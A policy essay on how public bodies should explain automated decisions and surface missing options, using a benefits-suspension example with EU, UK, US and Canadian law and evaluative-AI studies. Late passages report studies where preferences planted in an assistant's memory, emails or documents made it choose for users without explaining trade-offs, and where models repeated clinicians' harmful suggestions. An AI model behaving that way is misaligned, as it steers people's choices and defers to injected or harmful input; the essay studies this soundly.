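This argument covers the choice of options fairly easily. Lazar says an explanation of an act can describe "the option set available". He also wants explanations to show which people contributed to a result, with an audit trail from the decision back to the voters. By inference, the benefits office should be able to show who put only two buttons on the screen and who authorised that person to do it. It wouldn't have to explain every suspension, as long as it could provide an explanation on request that a reasonably competent citizen could follow.

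One of his examples is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent people debt notices for benefits it calculated they should not have received. It averaged people's income over time. If someone earned $26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months, averaging over the year would make it seem that she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no job. The arithmetic in her debt notice could be correct, but the fault was in the averaging rule, which a lawsuit revealed the government had no legal right to use.

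### What officials owe a claimant

Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that individuals have a right to explanation of their own. She bases it on "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to pursue her interests within institutions that have power over her. People need to know the rules in advance so they can plan, and they need reasons afterwards so they can contest mistakes. Lazar regards her argument as excellent and complementary to his.

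A duty to explain decisions may be owed to the public or to the person affected, and the two duties differ in who can complain. If a decision was right on its merits but the procedure was improper, Lazar thinks the person affected will often have no valid complaint, although the public will. Public scrutiny can also reveal patterns that no single claimant could see, such as an office that never corrects a record. But few voters will study a benefits screen, while a claimant who shares a name with another worker has an urgent reason to ask about it. It seems sensible to have both duties.

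Vredenburgh's argument extends to telling people what options they have. If the office tells the claimant which earnings counted against him, he can dispute the figure. If it also tells him that it has a procedure for correcting records, he knows what to ask for.

Explanations can also narrow the claimant's options. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, makes this objection to counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to change to get a different result. Usually several changes would work, and whoever chooses which to mention gains power over what the person tries next. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents how to get their child back. If it tells them to move to a new home, they will probably try, even if they can't see why moving would help. They gain a way to get their child back, but only by meeting conditions the system has selected.

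Pamuk would rather have officials justify the whole system, including what they wanted it to achieve, what they set it to optimise, and who gained or lost from it. One of her examples is the algorithm the UK government used to predict A-level grades after it cancelled exams during the pandemic. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. One of them might have learned from a counterfactual explanation that she should aim for a higher rank in her school. But the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. People could then trace the pattern to officials' choices, and after protests the head of the exams regulator resigned.

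Pamuk argues that this algorithm would have passed Lazar's test, because it was authorised, followed rules and broke no discrimination law. That may be a little unfair to Lazar, who also wants explanations to reveal value judgments so that the public can object to them. The problem was also easier to notice than a missing option, because students knew what grades they had expected and could see that something was wrong before anyone explained it.

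### Letting someone else narrow the list

The main argument against a right to have the options explained is that somebody has to shorten the list. The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that information uses up attention, so people with a lot of information have too little attention to give it. Suppose the office's manual has 30 procedures and a caseworker has ten minutes for each claim. She could spend 20 seconds on each procedure, or several minutes on each of three. If someone then had to give her reasons for leaving out the other 27, she would again have to divide her ten minutes among all 30.

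The person who shortens the list may also be better at shortening it than the caseworker is. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues, roughly, that people have reason to follow an authority if doing so helps them do what they already have reason to do. The caseworker already has reason to pay claimants the right amount. If a list drawn up by specialists helps her do that more often than her own search would, she should use it. Patients rely on a doctor in much the same way when the doctor discusses two treatments and doesn't mention the rest.

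Lazar replies that competence doesn't give anyone a right to govern, because a wise and benign dictator is still a dictator. But he accepts some opacity in medicine, where trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients usually have good reasons to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. These conditions often don't hold in government. An agency may save money while it withholds payments, so its interests and the claimant's can differ over whether to include corrections.

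So delegation can be legitimate, depending on how the agency arranges it. A good arrangement, based on Lazar's standards, would have a named person with legal authority shorten the list, using a rule that outsiders can read. Caseworkers could go beyond the list, and someone would regularly compare the list with the full manual, using a sample of real claims.

The rule for leaving out procedures has to be public because a rule can sound reasonable and still be bad. "Leave out any procedure that we use in fewer than 1% of cases" would save time, but caseworkers rarely use a procedure that their screen doesn't show. A procedure left out by accident would then stay out because it was rarely used.

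This arrangement is also practical, because a claimant needs only the rule, the name of whoever applied it, and a way to see the full manual. Nobody has to list every omitted option and give reasons for each, which would be as impossible as explaining a fact against every possible contrast.

### When is a score the decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a general legal right to explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation can make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

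The word "solely" seems to leave a large loophole, because an agency could have a caseworker click a button and call the decision human. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that its customers, such as the lender, made the decisions.

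The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court worried that if only the lender counted as having decided, nobody would have to explain anything, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

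By the same reasoning, the benefits tool's recommendation could count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. But the Court's test fits recommendations better than lists of options. Suppose caseworkers reject the tool's advice to suspend payments in 40% of cases and continue them. A court might well conclude that they don't draw strongly on the tool. Yet all of them, including those who rejected its advice, chose one of the two options it offered.

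### What must the explanation include?

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result. A company cannot just send a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, since most people would understand neither. If it claims the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

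The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Pamuk distrusts this kind of explanation. In the earlier scoring example, the office could tell the claimant that the tool would not have flagged him if he had stayed at his old address. That might satisfy the Court, but he would learn nothing about corrections.

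The phrase "personal data" limits the right further. If a model uses a claimant's file to choose his options, Article 15 seems to cover how it chooses them. But the office may not have to explain the choice if every claimant gets the same two options, because nobody used his data to choose them. If this inference from the judgment is right, claimants oddly have less protection against an omission that affects all of them than against one that affects a single person.

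An agency has less reason to keep secret the list of decisions it can make than the way it scores people. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) describes how a French social security agency at first refused to release the code of its welfare-scoring system, saying this would "give fraudsters the keys". That could be a fair concern about the weights in a score. But a fraudster gains little from learning that an agency corrects records, because he would still have to show that his record was wrong.

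### A right to know the system's role

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lets people ask for an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, even if the decisions were not solely automated. The explanation must cover "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

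The duty falls on the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. This discussion has called the deployer the "operator", a term the Act uses more broadly for developers, deployers and others. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include deciding whether someone is eligible for public benefits and whether to reduce or withdraw them.

A claimant could argue that explaining a tool's "role" includes disclosing the options it supplied. If those were the only two actions that the caseworker considered, supplying them was an important part of the tool's role. But "the main elements of the decision taken" points towards the action that the office chose, and an agency could argue that it had explained the tool's role by saying that the tool recommended suspension, so the wording doesn't guarantee that the claimant would win.

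### Could a tool that only assembles options escape?

Article 86 doesn't apply to some systems used for the purposes in Annex III, because the Act doesn't class them as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current wording. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if a system meets any one of four conditions, such as that its developer intends it "to perform a preparatory task" for an assessment. It never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their finances, health or reliability.

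Whether a tool that only lists options could use this exemption depends on how it makes the list.

| Tool in the benefits office | Does it profile claimants? | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each claimant's risk of fraud and lists actions to match | Yes | High-risk |
| Reads a claimant's file and suggests three actions, without a score | Probably, if it evaluates his finances or honesty | Probably high-risk |
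| Reads the office manual and drafts one list of actions for all payroll mismatches | No | Could claim the exemption |
| Shows a fixed list that a manager typed | No | The list alone is probably not an AI system |

The third tool is the difficult case. Its developer could argue that drafting a list is preparatory because a caseworker still makes every decision, and that meeting one condition is enough for an exemption. A claimant could answer that the conditions describe systems that don't materially influence outcomes, and that a list without corrections plainly does. Recital 53 of the Act supports the claimant, because it describes an exempt system as one with no impact on the substance of a decision. Its examples of preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and translating documents, are also more routine than drafting a list.

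The claimant has the better argument but may never get to make it, because the developer initially decides whether the exemption applies and documents that assessment before selling the system. So a developer who left out an option also judges whether leaving it out mattered. The condition further depends on what the developer *intends* the tool to do. A developer could describe the tool as a drafting aid in the instructions while caseworkers treat its list as complete.

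The Act limits this by requiring the developer to register the exempt system and to hand over the assessment if a national authority asks for it. The Act also gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, and an example about lists of options would be useful.

People have the least protection against the fixed list in the last row, although it may be the most restrictive. Mark and Morison point out that the Act's test for high-risk systems depends on their function in decision-making, not on technical details. But the test applies only to AI systems, and a list on a form can have the same function without being one.

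### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and came into force on 27 July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, the amendment delays the duties for many high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. For the uses in Annex III, including benefits, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

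The exemption for preparatory tasks has the same wording as in 2024. Developers who use it still have to register their systems, but the European Parliament and Council reduced the information they must provide. That could leave outsiders with less information when they look for tools that shape options.

Article 86 belongs to a different chapter from the duties on high-risk systems, so its date may not have moved with theirs and has to be checked separately in the Act's list of application dates. Even if it applies earlier, an agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

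The amendments also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. This matters for option sets because a caseworker who understands how the tool makes its list is more likely to look beyond it.

The Omnibus didn't amend the GDPR, so it doesn't affect *SCHUFA* or *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, though the Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025. Mark and Morison see a general trend since 2024 towards softer regulation of AI in the EU, the United States and China. The delays fit that trend, although the Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

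### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice and either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so lenders can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

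But the notice doesn't have to include much. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the lender can write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender that uses scores can pick the reasons by comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who just passed, and the commentary accepts either method. As with the benefits score earlier, a different comparison group can produce a different main reason. The commentary discourages giving more than four reasons, so with a dozen factors, the lender's choice of comparison group can determine which ones the applicant hears about.

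The notice also leaves out what else the lender could have offered. If she asked for $10,000, the lender might have been willing to lend her $4,000, but it doesn't have to say so. If it does offer $4,000 and she accepts, Regulation B doesn't treat the refusal of the $10,000 as an adverse action, so the lender doesn't have to give her reasons for it.

Despite these gaps, adverse action notices have an advantage over the European rules because they usually arrive without the applicant having to suspect that something went wrong. A benefits office could do the same by adding a line to each suspension letter about the other actions the office can take.

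### The reason for having the system at all

An expert group appointed by the European Commission proposed a wider standard in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). It wanted organisations to explain individual decisions, and also how far an AI system shapes their decision-making, how they designed it, and "the rationale for deploying it". An office that followed the guidelines would have to explain why it built a tool that flags claims for suspension instead of one that finds faulty payroll records. But the guidelines are voluntary, so a claimant can't take the office to court for ignoring them.

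When a public body bases a decision about someone on an algorithm, French law entitles that person to ask how, and how far, the algorithm contributed, which data and weights it used, and what operations it performed. "How far it contributed" could cover the algorithm's role in setting the options, but the rest concerns the individual's result. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) finds that European and French legal texts use the idea of explaining an algorithmic decision in several senses. Someone who asks for "an explanation" may therefore get a correct answer to a narrower question than the one they meant.

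### Do explanations mostly help the people who decide?

All these rules assume that explanations help the people who receive them, but *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) argues that they may mainly help the decision-makers who give them. Legal requirements to give reasons serve four purposes: to improve decisions, to let people challenge them, to respect the autonomy of everyone involved, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

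Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations from AI systems do badly at the first three. A judge who has to write down her reasons thinks more carefully because she cares about her reputation and about appeals, but these pressures don't affect a prediction model. Most techniques for explaining a model produce rough approximations that lay people can't interpret. Companies also have an incentive to choose a flattering explanation when the recipient wants to overturn the result. The paper raises doubts about respect for autonomy too, but leaves the philosophical question open.

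They think AI systems do very well at the fourth. They cite one study in which GPT-4 gave coherent explanations even for wrong answers, and another in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request if it came with an empty justification. So an explanation can increase people's trust without giving them any better reason for it.

This worry applies especially to missing options. A letter that explains why suspending payments was better than continuing them suggests that the office has weighed the alternatives. A claimant who reads it may be less likely to ask about a third option than one who got no reasons.

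But the argument proves less than its title suggests. It mostly assumes that a machine has replaced the human decision-maker, while in the benefits office a caseworker still signs the decision and an agency still designs the screen. If the agency had to publish its reason for leaving out corrections, its staff would have to look for one and might find none. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might affect designers and deployers, but they expect the effect to be small and want more research on it.

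Explaining an option set also doesn't require anyone to understand the inside of a neural network. Lazar makes a similar point in reply to the objection that humans can't really explain their own decisions either. An institution can still show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had authority. In the same way, it can show whether the manual contains a correction procedure and who left it off the screen.

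Explanations can also be used against the people who give them. In the humanities grants case, ChatGPT's rationales helped make the cancellations look considered, but once lawyers obtained them, they became evidence of how arbitrary the choices were. This was possible because the grantees could go to court and demand documents.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues concede that they offer no alternative to explanations, and their evidence doesn't compare people who received legally required explanations with people who received none. An agency could make that comparison by randomly sending claimants one of three letters: a bare notice of suspension, a notice with reasons, or a notice with reasons and a list of the other actions the office can take. If claimants who got the second letter won fewer appeals than those who got the first, the reasons would be protecting the office. If those who got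 the third letter won more than either of the other groups, many claimants had probably lacked an option they could have used.

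## How can the list of options be reopened?

A suspension letter can name other actions the office could take only if somebody has put them on a list. Five measures might add a missing option: letting caseworkers propose their own options, giving people a right to add one, publishing how the office made the list, involving claimants before anyone builds the tool, and deliberately searching for omissions. These measures give power to different people, and some could easily have failed to add "correct the record".

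### Bluster and Prudence

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller imagines two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it. When Miller surveyed an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

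Most tools that explain their recommendations resemble Bluster. For important decisions that people make fairly rarely, Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which works more like Prudence. The person picks an option to examine, and the tool shows evidence for and against it without making a recommendation.

This might help a caseworker who hasn't thought of correcting the record. A list of evidence against suspending would include the other worker with the same name, whom the tailored explanation left out, and reading about him might give her the idea. (This is an inference, and it assumes that the tool has a field for shared names.)

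The designer of an evaluative AI tool still has control over the options. In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely, so somebody has to decide how unlikely a diagnosis must be before the tool makes it less prominent.

Three experiments with members of the public compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), participants judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), participants judged how likely it was that someone earned more than the median income. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme.

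| Experiment | Participants | Accuracy with evidence instead of a recommendation | Time with evidence | Time with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 302 | Better | 18.1 minutes in total | 17.9 minutes in total |
| Kornowicz | 375 | No significant difference | 51.7 seconds per answer | 41.2 seconds per answer |
| Benk and Miller | 290 | No significant difference | 48.5 seconds per answer | 28.9 seconds per answer |

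In the house-price experiment, people who saw evidence for all three prices agreed with the model's wrong predictions 53% of the time, compared with 74% for people who saw a recommendation. They also rejected more of its correct predictions (24% compared with 18%). For one house, the evidence pointed to the wrong price, and everyone followed it.

Kornowicz let people open the evidence by clicking a button, and only 63% opened both sides every time. Benk and Miller found that people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they answered that the theme was present, an effect that did not show up in accuracy scores. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as people without AI. If caseworkers respond similarly, a recommendation to suspend might lead them to suspend on less evidence.

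All three experiments fixed the possible answers in advance, so they show how people weigh the options on a list, not whether people think of others. A small study by Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, comes closer to testing this. In it, 21 people adjusted an investment portfolio, choosing from 31 funds. One assistant recommended funds, and the other asked people to write down their own plan and then commented on it. The commenting assistant led to slightly better portfolios, but fewer people said it gave them new insights (52% against 67%). One participant complained that it was too "stuck in my way of doing things".

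Evaluative AI mainly gives power to people who already know their options. An experienced caseworker could enter "correct the record" as an option and get a fair account of it. A new colleague might examine "suspend" and "continue" more carefully but still choose only between those two.

### Six in ten councils chose differently

A right to add an option would help the new colleague if the claimant or someone else in the office could use it. An English case about a public consultation went part of the way towards such a right. Haringey, a London council, consulted residents on its plan to cut council tax relief for all claimants by between 18% and 22%. According to Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC [2014] UKSC 56*, the council presented the cut as the inevitable result of reduced central funding, although it could have raised council tax, spent less on services or used its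 reserves. Its officers had considered other options and rejected them without telling residents. Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014) adds that about six in ten councils made different choices.

The Supreme Court held unanimously that the consultation was unlawful. Lord Reed, one of the judges, said that people need "an outline of the realistic alternatives" and the main reason for the council's choice. The Justice Gap, a law magazine, reports that providing this would not have been onerous. The residents won the case but did not get a new consultation. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014) explains that the court thought ordering one would be disproportionate, and by then the scheme had been running for more than 18 months.

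Later case law has limited the ruling. 11KBW, a group of barristers, describes a decision by Stewart J that fairness only sometimes requires a council to consult on options it has discarded. A council may present just its preferred option if the consultation document isn't misleading. A letter that presents suspending and continuing as the only options seems misleading, although these cases concern policy consultations, not decisions about one person.

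Telling people about an alternative also doesn't let them add one of their own. American environmental law comes closer to allowing this. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study alternatives to major projects, and members of the public can suggest others when they comment on a draft of the study. These comments sometimes lead an agency to change its alternatives, and occasionally to prefer a new one.

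The agency still judges which suggestions are reasonable, and courts often accept its judgment. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, count 32 federal appeals court decisions that year. Agencies won 22 of them outright, though not all the disputes were about alternatives. In one 2025 case, a wildfire led the Forest Service to shrink a forest-thinning project by 69% between its draft and final versions. Mondaq's *Cumulative Impacts Analysis of Forest Thinning Project Inadequate Under NEPA* reports that the agency didn't have to take comments again or consider new alternatives, although it lost on another point. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2025) warns that agencies may use a recent Supreme Court ruling to justify shortening public comment.

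A caseworker's version of this right could be a blank field next to the two buttons. In *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, a 2025 study of ways to collect information from clients, some participants found AI-generated answer options too restrictive when none fitted. One disliked having to press "Let me describe it" and wait before typing. A busy caseworker would probably be less patient, so how the field works matters.

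The tool would also have to explain the new option as fully as the others. Suppose a caseworker types "correct the record" and the tool accepts it but still explains only why suspending is better than continuing. The caseworker would then have only her own reasoning about the new option. The tool needs to compare all three actions and mention the other worker with the same name, who is now relevant to the choice.

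The right favours people who have the time and knowledge to object. The claimant with the common name would probably use it if he heard about the suspension before his payments stopped. But his objection might correct only his own record. The office would therefore also need to review what people add and put useful suggestions on everyone's screen.

### What departments have to publish

Publishing the question, the prompt and the rejected options would let outsiders object on behalf of claimants who don't know what to ask. Britain and Canada both require some disclosure about government algorithms, but it is more general.

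British departments describe their tools using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Under the *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, relevant tools include those that could affect someone's eligibility for a programme, which would cover the benefits tool. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out which organisations must take part and how they should handle sensitive information. But the current guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, requires an organisation to publish a record "or show how you plan to publish" one, so an organisation can meet the commitment before it has published anything.

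An early version of the *Algorithmic transparency data standard* included a field called "alternatives considered". The field follows others on the tool's scope and benefits, so it seems to mean alternatives to the tool, such as asking employers to check their payroll records. That information would be useful, but a department could fill in all three fields honestly without mentioning that its screen offers only two options.

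Canada's rules are stricter about timing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a senior official to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and release the results before a system goes into use, and to update the assessment when the system's functions change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it. *Progress on AI in government* reports that the government made some of these questions more detailed in June 2025. Systems with an impact level of 2 or higher also need a peer review, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

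It is hard to tell how well agencies comply in either country, because a register lists only the tools that departments have declared. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, names several Canadian bodies that have used the assessment, including the federal police and the employment and transport agencies, but these examples don't show what share of their systems they have assessed. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of publication among the problems, which suggests that some assessments appeared too late to be of much use. A researcher could measure compliance better by randomly sampling government software contracts and checking how many of the tools have a published record.

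Even if everyone complied, a duty to publish rejected options would not reveal options that were left out without anyone rejecting them. Haringey's officers had rejected their alternatives, so they would have had something to disclose. But if the benefits tool has two buttons because a developer copied an old form, nobody rejected "correct the record", and a truthful disclosure would list no rejected options.

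An office that published only its prompt could also leave out what had narrowed the AI's answer. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested AI assistants on 20 questions in which the right choice depended on the user's values. Judges noted when an assistant told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. This almost never happened when the assistant's stored memory about the user was neutral. When the memory contained a planted preference, it happened in 95% of one model's answers and 80% of another's, although two models stayed at 5% or below. Placing the same preference in an email, a search result or a document had similar effects.

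Few claimants would read a published record, but publishing it gives power to journalists, lawyers and claimants' groups, who have time to compare it with the office manual.

### Asking claimants before the tool exists

The other measures add an option to a tool that somebody has already designed. If claimants helped define the problem, they might change the tool itself. People whose payments had stopped because of a payroll error could have suggested predicting which records are wrong instead of which claims to suspend. The explanations would then cover shared names and duplicate filings from the start.

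In a 2015 consultation, people in Taiwan found some agreement on rules for Uber, which shows that a government can let the public help formulate a question. But the participants were formulating a regulation rather than a target for a model, so applying the result to AI tools is an inference. It is also hard to say how much difference the consultation made, because nobody knows what the officials would have decided without it.

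Participation can fail at several points. The organisers choose whom to invite. A typical claimant may never have had a wrong record, so the benefits office would learn more from people who had won appeals. It would also have to ask them early, since English law expects authorities to consult while their plans can still change. Officials can also lose an answer after hearing it, as they did when they shortened the list of themes in the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures.

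Reopening the list of options also takes people's time, usually unpaid. A claimants' organisation with staff can attend six meetings about a model's target more easily than someone who works shifts, so the organisation may gain more influence than the people it represents.

### Searching for what is missing

The simplest way to find an omission is to compare the list with the office's manual. When a language model writes the list, somebody can also reword the question, ask a second system, or ask experts to write their own list.

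Asking repeatedly works if the model occasionally mentions the missing option. Suppose each answer has an independent 15% chance of suggesting that the record be corrected. The chance of seeing that option at least once is then 56% after five attempts and 96% after twenty. Repetition won't help if nothing in the model's training or the file ever leads it to suggest the option.

The office should keep every option, even one that appears only once. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the opposite rule on medical cases. They ran each model 20 times and kept only recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs. This cut the rate at which models repeated a doctor's severely harmful suggestions from 41.0% to 9.7%. The rule is a sensible way to remove bad options, but it would also remove a good one that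 appeared in only three of the 20 runs.

Lopez and colleagues also compared the models' lists with experts' lists, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. When the models worked alone, 66% of their lists of possible diagnoses shared at least three items with the expert's list. Only 20% of their lists of next steps shared that many, and 9% shared none. Actions seem harder to agree on than causes, at least in these cases, so an office that compares two lists of actions will probably find many differences and will need somebody to decide which ones matter.

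A second system can check the first only if it doesn't see the first system's list. When Lopez and colleagues showed 21 model configurations a doctor's list that lacked the correct diagnosis, 14 became significantly less likely to include that diagnosis themselves. The average drop was 5.4 percentage points, but for GPT-4o it was almost 30. Configurations that reasoned for longer were mostly less affected. A caseworker who asks a chatbot "Should I suspend or continue this claim?" may therefore get the same two options back. Three newer models regained the lost accuracy when the prompt made clear that the doctor was uncertain, so the caseworker might do better to add that her list could be incomplete.

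The caseworker may stop looking for other options if she sees the system's list before writing her own, and if the system is given hers first, it may leave out the same options she did. They could instead produce their lists separately and then compare them.

Outside experts can be limited by habit too. Reviewers who have spent ten years with a two-button screen might not think of a third action that somebody from the corrections team would suggest immediately. Whoever picks the reviewers and writes the manual holds most of the power in this measure.

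### Five measures and one wrong record

In the benefits office, the measures would probably have worked like this.

| Measure | Would it have surfaced "correct the record"? | Who gains most power |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for and against the caseworker's own options | Only if she knew the procedure, or the evidence made her think of it | Experienced caseworkers |
| A right to add an option | Yes, if the claimant got notice in time or a colleague spoke up | People able to object |
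| Publishing the question, prompt and rejected options | Yes, if somebody had rejected corrections or a reader checked the manual | Lawyers, journalists and claimants' groups |
| Claimants helping to formulate the problem | Probably, if they included people with wrong records | Participants and those who invite them |
| Searching for omissions | Yes, by comparing the screen with the manual | Reviewers and the manual's authors |

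Comparing the screen with the manual is the most reliable of these methods, and it might take one person an afternoon. It works because the office already had a written procedure for correcting records. If the office had never created one, the manual would be no help, and claimants would be the people most likely to point out that one was needed.

Rewording a prompt would not add a third option to a tool that can only output "suspend" or "continue". None of the five measures would change performance targets that discourage caseworkers from using such an option.

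### Does a longer list waste attention?

Decision-tailored explanations are meant to save time, so lengthening the list of options partly defeats their purpose. In the experiment by Benk and Miller, people who explored the evidence took about 20 seconds longer per answer than people who got a recommendation. At that rate, a caseworker with 40 claims a day would spend about 13 more minutes on them. Real claims are more complicated than the experiment's word puzzles, so the added time could be longer.

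This objection is strongest against measures that take time on every claim. The office would compare its screen with the manual only once for each version of the tool and involve claimants in formulating the problem only once. An unused blank field takes almost no time.

The office can also show an option only when it might be the best one. Under the made-up harm figures given at the start, correcting the record is better than suspending when the chance of a wrong record is above 20%, and better than continuing when that chance is below about 67%. The tool could show "correct the record" when its estimate falls within that range, widened by a margin for error, and otherwise leave it out to keep the list short.

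Asking a language model to be brief is a riskier way to save attention. In *Remembered as Brief*, a request to "keep it simple" led assistants to choose for the user without explaining the trade-off in 15% to 55% of answers, depending on the model. A rule for which options to leave out, and when, is easier to check than a general request for a shorter answer.

### Who decides what counts as realistic?

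Under all these measures, somebody still has to set the 20% threshold, choose which claimants to invite and decide whether a proposed option is "realistic" (Lord Reed's word). If the agency that saves money by withholding payments makes all of these choices, it could refuse every suggestion and then cite its challenge procedure as proof that the list is fair.

Someone has to be able to reject suggestions, because an office that accepted every one would soon have an unusable screen. But the office can keep that decision away from people who benefit from a rejection. The corrections team should give evidence because it knows the most about corrections, but it shouldn't have the final say, because adding a corrections option to the screen would lengthen its queue.

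If a suggestion lapses unless a manager approves it, the manager can also block it by doing nothing. The office could reverse this default, so that a lawful suggestion goes on the screen after 30 days unless a named official refuses it and publishes the reason. The official would still have agenda-setting power but would have to use it openly. The claimant could then challenge a refusal, whereas he might never discover a nondecision.
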